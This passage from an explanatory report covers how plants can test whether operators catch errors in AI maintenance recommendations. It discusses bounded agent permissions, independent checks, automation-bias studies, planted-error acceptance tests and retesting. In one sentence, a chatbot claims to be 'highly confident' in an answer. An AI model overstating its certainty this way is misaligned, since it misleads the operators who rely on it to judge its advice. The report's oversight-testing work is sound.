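An agent for the circulating water pumps could use the bounded design from Alhazmi's study. It could request a manual reading, draft a work order or reserve an inspection slot, but would have no command to cancel work, close an alert or change a limit. Before a work order goes out, ordinary software can check that the equipment number exists, that the procedure is the current version and that enough other pumps are running.

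### What the operator should see

Suppose a language model recommends an inspection because a bearing is running hot. The operator should be able to judge the advice without relying on the generated paragraph:

| Item | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Action proposed | Inspect the outboard bearing of pump 3 by Thursday. The pump stays in service until then. | The operator approves this exact action, and the software can't change it afterwards. |
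| Underlying reading | 12 °F above normal for this load, measured at 14:00 | The display takes the number straight from the plant computer, not from the generated text. |
| Sources | Section of the bearing manual and two past work orders, with dates | Each link opens the passage itself. A warning marks anything out of date. |
| Independent check | A technician measures the bearing with a handheld thermometer. | The check uses neither the same sensor nor the same language model. |

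Asking the language model whether it is sure is not an independent check. When Lybeck and colleagues asked Idaho's chatbot whether it was sure of one of its answers, it replied that it was "highly confident". A second language model isn't independent either if it receives the same faulty reading or outdated work order.

The generated explanation can go below these items, labeled as generated. The plant should store it with the model version, the question and the documents retrieved, so that engineers can find out whether an error came from the sensor, the diagnosis, the search or the wording. If the language model is unavailable, the reading, the alert and the override controls should keep working.

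## Testing whether operators catch the model's errors

An operator may approve a wrong recommendation even when the screen shows the right reading, source and independent check. To find out whether operators catch errors, a plant has to give them some wrong recommendations and record what they do.

### What to measure

Overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. An operator who accepts everything makes 90 correct decisions and catches no errors. Another operator accepts 81 of the 90 right recommendations and rejects eight of the ten wrong ones. That operator makes only 89 correct decisions but has stopped eight mistakes. A test should therefore record:

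- the share of right recommendations that operators accept;
- the share of wrong recommendations they reject, with separate figures for false alarms, missed faults and wrong diagnoses;
- the time they take;
- the quality of the final decision.

The final decision needs its own score because an operator may reject a wrong diagnosis and then order the wrong repair. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, written for power-grid control rooms, offers three useful measures: the time until the user puts a plan into effect, how much the plan changes on the grid, and how far equipment remains outside its limits. The researchers had tried the method on only one pilot participant, so it is a template for a test and not evidence about operators.

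It also helps to ask for a decision before showing the advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, use this method to calculate two rates from the cases where the person's first decision differs from the AI's:

over-reliance = switches to wrong advice ÷ all disagreements with wrong advice

under-reliance = refusals to switch to right advice ÷ all disagreements with right advice.

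These rates separate people whom the advice misled from people who would have made the same mistake alone. But deciding before seeing the advice may make people more careful than they are at work, so a plant should also test some cases in the normal order.

### Operator, model and both together

A plant should compare three conditions in its tests, which are the operator alone, the model alone, and the operator using the model. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They still did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, according to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

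In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. The 2024 analysis is probably the better guide to pump diagnosis, since the 2026 one excluded simple predictive models and classifiers.

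Combining a person with an AI improved performance when the person was the better of the two and reduced it when the AI was. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses in the 2024 analysis came in decision tasks, while people creating content gained from AI. It also notes that the 2022 and 2023 studies showed no overall effect.

Maintenance diagnosis is a decision task. If a fouling model is better than the plant's operators, their overrides may make the average decision worse. This is a serious objection to the assumption that a human check always adds safety. However, a test that gives the operator and the model the same data leaves out the operator's main advantage, which is information the model lacks, such as yesterday's repair. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI did different parts of the task. That finding is exploratory, but it supports asking operators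 to check sensors and recent work instead of repeating the model's diagnosis.

### Trust scores and automation bias

Automation bias affects experts as well as novices. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. The drop was smaller among more experienced radiologists.

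Questionnaires about trust are easier to run than tests that give operators wrong advice, but a high score is desirable only if the model is reliable. Srinivasan and Thomason asked doctors to diagnose patients from written symptoms with help from a simulated AI, and to rate their trust in it after each case. When trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, against 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, against 40% otherwise. Trust therefore predicts behaviour, but raising it leads people to accept more wrong advice even as they reject correct advice less often.

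Two groups can also report the same level of trust but behave differently. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some knowledge of AI to check 20 alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The AI was wrong on six. One group saw no explanations, another saw a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a chatbot about the same evidence.

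Trust was almost identical with the dashboard (4.20) and the chatbot (4.23). But when people had judged an alert correctly and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard, and 11% with the chatbot.

Explanations raised overall accuracy from 62% to 74% with the dashboard and 71% with the chatbot. But accepting every AI verdict would have scored 70%, so much of the gain may have come from agreeing with the AI more often. A plant that looked only at accuracy and trust would have considered both tools successful.

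In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants said they valued explanations, and eye-tracking showed that they looked at them. Yet the explanations did not significantly change how much advice participants accepted or how confident they were. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that in a larger experiment by Bansal and colleagues, with over 1,500 participants, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's decisions, even wrong ones.

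### An experiment on maintenance advice

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G. (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, tested explanations on a maintenance task with 24 chemical engineering students, ten of whom had worked in the process industry. The students judged whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, had a minor malfunction or had failed. A decision aid gave its own answer each time.

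Each student completed 48 trials, 12 with each of four displays. One display showed no explanation, one showed the weight of each sensor feature, one showed if-then decision rules, and one showed both. The aid was wrong in eight trials, two per display. In four of these it used the wrong features, and in the other four it gave the features the wrong weights.

The display had no significant effect on whether students rejected wrong advice (p = 0.83) or accepted right advice, or on their trust, workload, confidence or response time. This is evidence against assuming that explanations help, but it doesn't show that they have no effect. The 24 students saw only two errors each with every display, which gave them 48 chances per display to catch an error. The published figures imply that feature weights multiplied the odds of catching one by 1.42, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 3.4, so the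 true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain.

The students also had little need for the explanations, because the researchers had taught them to work out the answer themselves by reading five values, comparing them with thresholds and averaging the resulting probabilities. Operators at a plant rarely have a complete method for checking a model by hand. The researchers also simplified the model to five features per component and set the weights themselves, so the explanations may have been easier to follow than real ones.

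### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had a much more encouraging result in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. All saw a picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. One of the two groups also saw a heatmap marking where the AI suspected a defect.

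The heatmaps raised workers' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on good boards and on defective boards, from 88.6% to 96.3%. The AI alone scored 95.6%. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, while workers without them overruled 86.4%. Workers with heatmaps also accepted more of the AI's correct predictions and took no longer, at about five seconds per board.

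The researchers then gave 113 radiologists a similar task, finding lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8% because the radiologists who had them accepted more of the correct predictions. But this time heatmaps did not help people catch errors. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without. Senoner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions, which was true only in the factory experiment.

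Both experiments also included few distinct AI errors. The AI's published scores imply that it was wrong on about five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. Many people judged each of these images, but one with an unusually clear heatmap could still have a large effect on the result.

| Experiment | People | Wrong advice per person | Effect of explanations on resisting wrong advice |
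|---|---|---|---|
| Rajabiyazdi and colleagues, hydraulic parts | 24 | 8 | No significant effect |
| Senoner and colleagues, circuit boards | 48 | About 5 | Overruled 97%, up from 86% |
| Senoner and colleagues, X-rays | 113 | About 5 | Overruled 51%, against 58% without |
| Nguyen and colleagues, drone alerts | 57 | 6 | Kept a correct first answer in 11–29% of cases, down from 57% |

### Why the task matters

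A factory worker who sees a red patch on a heatmap can compare that part of the board with the same part of the faultless board. If nothing is missing or damaged, the worker has good evidence that the AI is wrong. But a radiologist who looks at the marked part of an X-ray may still be unsure whether a faint shadow is a lesion.

Experiments with mazes support this account. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a study in which online workers received AI solutions to mazes. Highlighting the AI's route reduced over-reliance, especially in the hardest mazes, by making it obvious when the route crossed a wall. Explanations made no difference when the maze was easy, or when both the maze and the explanation were difficult.

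A chart of feature weights for a pump is more like the difficult explanation, because it may show that the bearing temperature drove the diagnosis but doesn't show the operator whether the bearing is hot. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) found little benefit from such charts in decisions about business processes. Among people told that the AI was highly accurate, those who saw feature importance averaged 2.14 correct decisions out of four before the explanation and 2.21 after it. The average for those who saw rules went from 2.27 to 2.23.

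For the pump, the closest equivalent to a good heatmap is an explanation that identifies where someone can check the diagnosis, such as "The outlet thermometer accounts for most of this diagnosis, and a technician can measure the pipe's temperature by hand." The plant would need its own test to learn whether such explanations help operators catch as many errors as the heatmaps did.

#### Ranges and levels of explanation

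Counterfactual explanations can give a range instead of one value. For the pump, this might be "the model would advise waiting at any temperature difference from 12 to 14 °F." Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested such ranges on 236 people who estimated house prices with an AI's help. Ranges significantly improved people's estimates compared with no explanation, but single-value counterfactuals and feature importance did not.

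The paper says its results clearly show that ranges are superior, but it found no significant differences between the types of explanation. Ranges also did not help people predict the AI's estimate for a new house. When participants had to choose between the AI's estimate and their own, those who had seen ranges chose the AI's more often. This was often sensible, because the AI tended to be more accurate, but the experiment doesn't show whether ranges would help an operator catch a wrong recommendation.

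In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) studied experienced press-line operators, the right kind of user, but only three of them. They made maintenance decisions with two displays. One showed only warnings and error codes, and the other added causes, confidence and suggested repairs. Apak reports steadier trust and better awareness with the fuller display, but gives no figures for accuracy or response time. The operators also saw the same four faults on both displays, so they may have remembered some answers.

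### "Trust but verify" at nuclear plants

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory base their approach to trust on the habits of nuclear plant staff, who do not rely on one source of data for a decision. In their 2023 report, Walker and colleagues call this "trust but verify". Staff may follow the model's recommendation, but they check other information first. In an earlier evaluation of the software, participants treated the fouling model as one more source of evidence.

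This is a sensible way to introduce a model because staff can keep a habit that protects them. But it works only if the other information is independent of the model's sensors, so testers should record which evidence operators checked before deciding.

The 2023 report includes a survey of 32 people at a nuclear technology conference who had seen a reduced version of the software. Of these, 27 agreed that it showed enough information for them to trust its recommendation, and 28 said the explanation chart made them more comfortable with it. Opinion was divided on two harder questions:

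| Question | Yes | Neutral | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable making decisions without fully understanding the algorithm? | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| Would trust the model over their own conclusion? | 7 | 16 | 9 |

Walker and colleagues conclude that people who had enough information to trust a recommendation would likely be comfortable acting on it without understanding the algorithm. Respondents' answers on these two points were moderately correlated, but only about a third said they would be comfortable. The researchers also acknowledge that the respondents were probably not the maintenance analysts who would use the software.

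For the 2024 report, Walker and colleagues questioned employees at an innovation event at the utility that owns Salem. Between 14 and 24 employees answered each question after a demonstration of two to five minutes. Most said that nothing on the display was unnecessary, and several wanted more information, such as vibration data and the time to failure. Three remarks reflected a fear that AI would replace them.

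The researchers then interviewed seven people with maintenance experience, who explored the software remotely by telling a researcher where to click. Most said they used the feature-importance table to verify the diagnosis. One of the seven could not correctly state the model's current diagnosis. This is only one person, but an operator who misreads the diagnosis can't judge whether it is wrong.

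These studies helped improve the display, but they did not measure whether people catch wrong diagnoses. The 2023 report proposes an experiment that comes closer. Participants would decide whether to perform or delay maintenance in 12 scenarios, some with the model's recommendation and some without. The researchers would record accuracy and speed, but their main measure would be confidence, which they would interpret as a sign of better decision-making. That is a mistake, because a wrong recommendation can also make people more confident. The main measure should be accuracy, with a separate score for scenarios in which the model is wrong.

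Some employees at the 2024 event suggested a better design, in which users enter their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. The researchers see this as a way to build trust through repeated agreement. The design would also record every case in which the model changed a user's mind.

### Learning from real overrides

A plant needs to compare its override records with what technicians later found, because experiments can't show whether its own overrides prevent failures.

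A good test of whether operators catch the model's errors is to compare how often the alerts they reject are real with how often the alerts they accept are real. In the earlier example, 45 of 244 alerts were real. Suppose operators reject 100 of the alerts and 95 of those turn out to be false. Then 5% of the rejected alerts were real, compared with 28% of the accepted ones, so these operators can tell real alerts from false ones. The share of overrides that proved correct is a more obvious measure but a poor one. Here it is 95%, but rejecting alerts at random would have been right 82% of the time.

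The operators' overrides may still have increased costs. At $5,000 per inspection and $500,000 per failure, rejecting 100 alerts saved $500,000 but left five faults that could cost $2.5 million in total. The operators judged the pumps well but rejected alerts on too little evidence.

The plant can assess extra inspections the same way. If operators order 50 inspections that the model did not recommend and technicians find three faults, the fault rate is 6%. That is far above the 0.05% chance of a fault in an average week without an alert, so the operators are adding useful information.

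Both calculations require knowing the actual condition of the pumps that operators left alone. On dangerous equipment, technicians should inspect the machine behind every rejected alert at the next safe opportunity. For other equipment, a random sample is enough. The sample has to be random because technicians who choose which pumps to open will probably choose the ones that look worst.

### An acceptance test with planted errors

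Real errors may take years to accumulate, so a plant should test operators with planted errors before it relies on the model. Each error needs a known correct response and some evidence that an attentive operator could find. For the circulating water pump, the errors might include:

| Planted error | What the display shows | Evidence against it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Fouling; clean the waterbox | Thermometer replaced yesterday; hand-measured pressure normal | Hold the order and check the thermometer |
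| Missed fault | Healthy | Technician reports high inlet pressure | Order an inspection |
| Wrong diagnosis | Fouling | Two other models indicate a diffuser fault; pressure normal | Investigate the diffuser before cleaning |
| Frozen sensor | Healthy, with a steady temperature | The reading has not changed at all for two days | Treat as no valid data and start hand readings |
| Outdated baseline | Healthy, with motor current at 234 amps | Current was 220 amps after the last cleaning | Ask for a new baseline and check for fouling |

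The test should run on a training copy of the display that replays old data. A planted "healthy" result on the live system could hide a real fault, and a planted false alarm could send technicians to open a sound pump. Operators should know in advance that the test includes errors, but not how many will appear or when. Managers should not use the results to punish anyone.

#### How many errors to plant

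Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If operators catch all *n* planted errors, the 95% lower bound on their true catch rate is

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n).

For 30 errors this is about 90%. Operators with a true catch rate of 90% would catch all 30 only about 4% of the time, so a perfect score makes a lower rate unlikely. One miss reduces the bound noticeably:

| Errors planted | Lower bound if all caught | Lower bound if one missed |
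|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69% | 53% |
| 30 | 90% | 85% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |

A plant that wants to show a 90% catch rate while allowing one miss must test operators on 46 errors. It must choose that number beforehand, because adding trials until the score looks good invalidates the bound.

A practical test could give each of ten operators 30 recommendations, three of them wrong, for a total of 30 errors in 300 recommendations. The errors should all be different, so that one easy case doesn't count ten times. To pass, the operators would have to catch all 30 errors and accept at least 243 of the 270 correct recommendations. Without the second requirement, they could pass by rejecting everything. They would also have to make each decision early enough for the plant to act on it.

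The bound assumes that the trials are independent, which is only roughly true when one person handles three of them. If nine operators catch every error and the tenth misses all three, the total is 27 out of 30, but the tenth operator's shifts may have almost no protection. The plant should check each person's results for this, but three trials are too few to certify an individual, since catching all three gives a lower bound of only 37%.

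The same limit applies to each kind of error. If the 30 errors include six frozen sensors and operators catch them all, the lower bound on the catch rate for frozen sensors is 61%. If missed faults are a particular concern, the test should include at least 30 of them.

For comparison, operators should also diagnose a similar set of cases without the model, and the developers should score the model alone on all the cases. If operators catch fewer faults with the model than without it, the plant should not introduce it in that form.

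### Workload and rare errors

People who judge 30 cases in a quiet room, knowing that some are wrong, will look harder for errors than they would on a night shift. A more realistic test would deliver about three cases a day over ten working days, among normal alerts, phone calls and shift handovers. Some cases should arrive at night or when the usual expert is away.

The share of errors is harder to make realistic. In the earlier pump example, a fault was present in only 5 of 9,756 weeks without an alert. To include 30 missed faults at that rate, a test would need about 58,500 component-weeks of data. Any practical test will therefore contain far more errors than normal work, which may make operators more suspicious. Similarly, 14% of the images in Senoner and colleagues' study showed a defect or lesion, more than inspectors or radiologists would normally see.

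A short test therefore probably overestimates how well operators catch errors at work. After acceptance, the plant can keep testing them with an occasional planted case on the training display, perhaps one a month for each operator. If operators catch 30 of 30 during the test but only 15 of the next 20, the original score no longer reflects their performance.

Low workload can be as harmful as high workload. Walker and colleagues (2024) cite research suggesting that vigilance declines after about ten minutes of monitoring. An operator who watches a screen of "healthy" pumps all day is poorly placed to notice one that the model has mislabeled. It's better to give the operator an active task, such as comparing the model's output for one pump with a hand reading each shift.

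### Skill loss

The 2024 report also warns that automation can turn experts into novices when they no longer have active tasks to perform. An operator may pass the acceptance test because they spent years diagnosing pumps without a model. Five years later, the same operator may be out of practice, and newer colleagues may never have diagnosed a pump without one.

Testing operators without the model provides a baseline for measuring whether they lose diagnostic skill after it is introduced. Suppose they diagnose 85% of cases correctly on their own before the model arrives, and 70% two years later. Their results with the model may look unchanged, because the model is usually right, but they have become less able to notice when it is wrong or to take over when it fails. The plant should repeat the unaided test at least once a year and schedule regular practice without the model. New staff should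 learn to diagnose pumps on their own before they use the model.

### Retesting after a model change

A more accurate model doesn't necessarily make the plant safer. Suppose the old model makes ten dangerous errors a year and operators catch 90% of them, so one gets through. If a new model makes only five, but operators have come to trust it and catch only 60%, two get through.

There is some evidence that good AI advice can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters received either high-quality AI advice or deliberately imperfect advice. Those with the better AI read the résumés less carefully and performed worse. Recruitment is very different from maintenance, but an operator who hasn't seen the model make an error for a year has a similar reason to stop checking.

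The amount of retesting should depend on what has changed. After a routine retraining, a few new planted cases may be enough if the old and new versions give nearly the same advice and explanations on stored cases. The plant should repeat the full test if the new version makes different kinds of errors, uses a different explanation method or relies on different sensors. It should also repeat the full test after a display redesign, even if the model is the same.

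Each retest needs new errors, since operators may remember those from earlier tests. Some should be in cases the old version of the model would have got right, because operators used to that version have no reason to expect errors there. Until the operators pass, the plant can keep using the old version while the new one runs in the background. If the old version is no longer safe, the plant can return to scheduled inspections.
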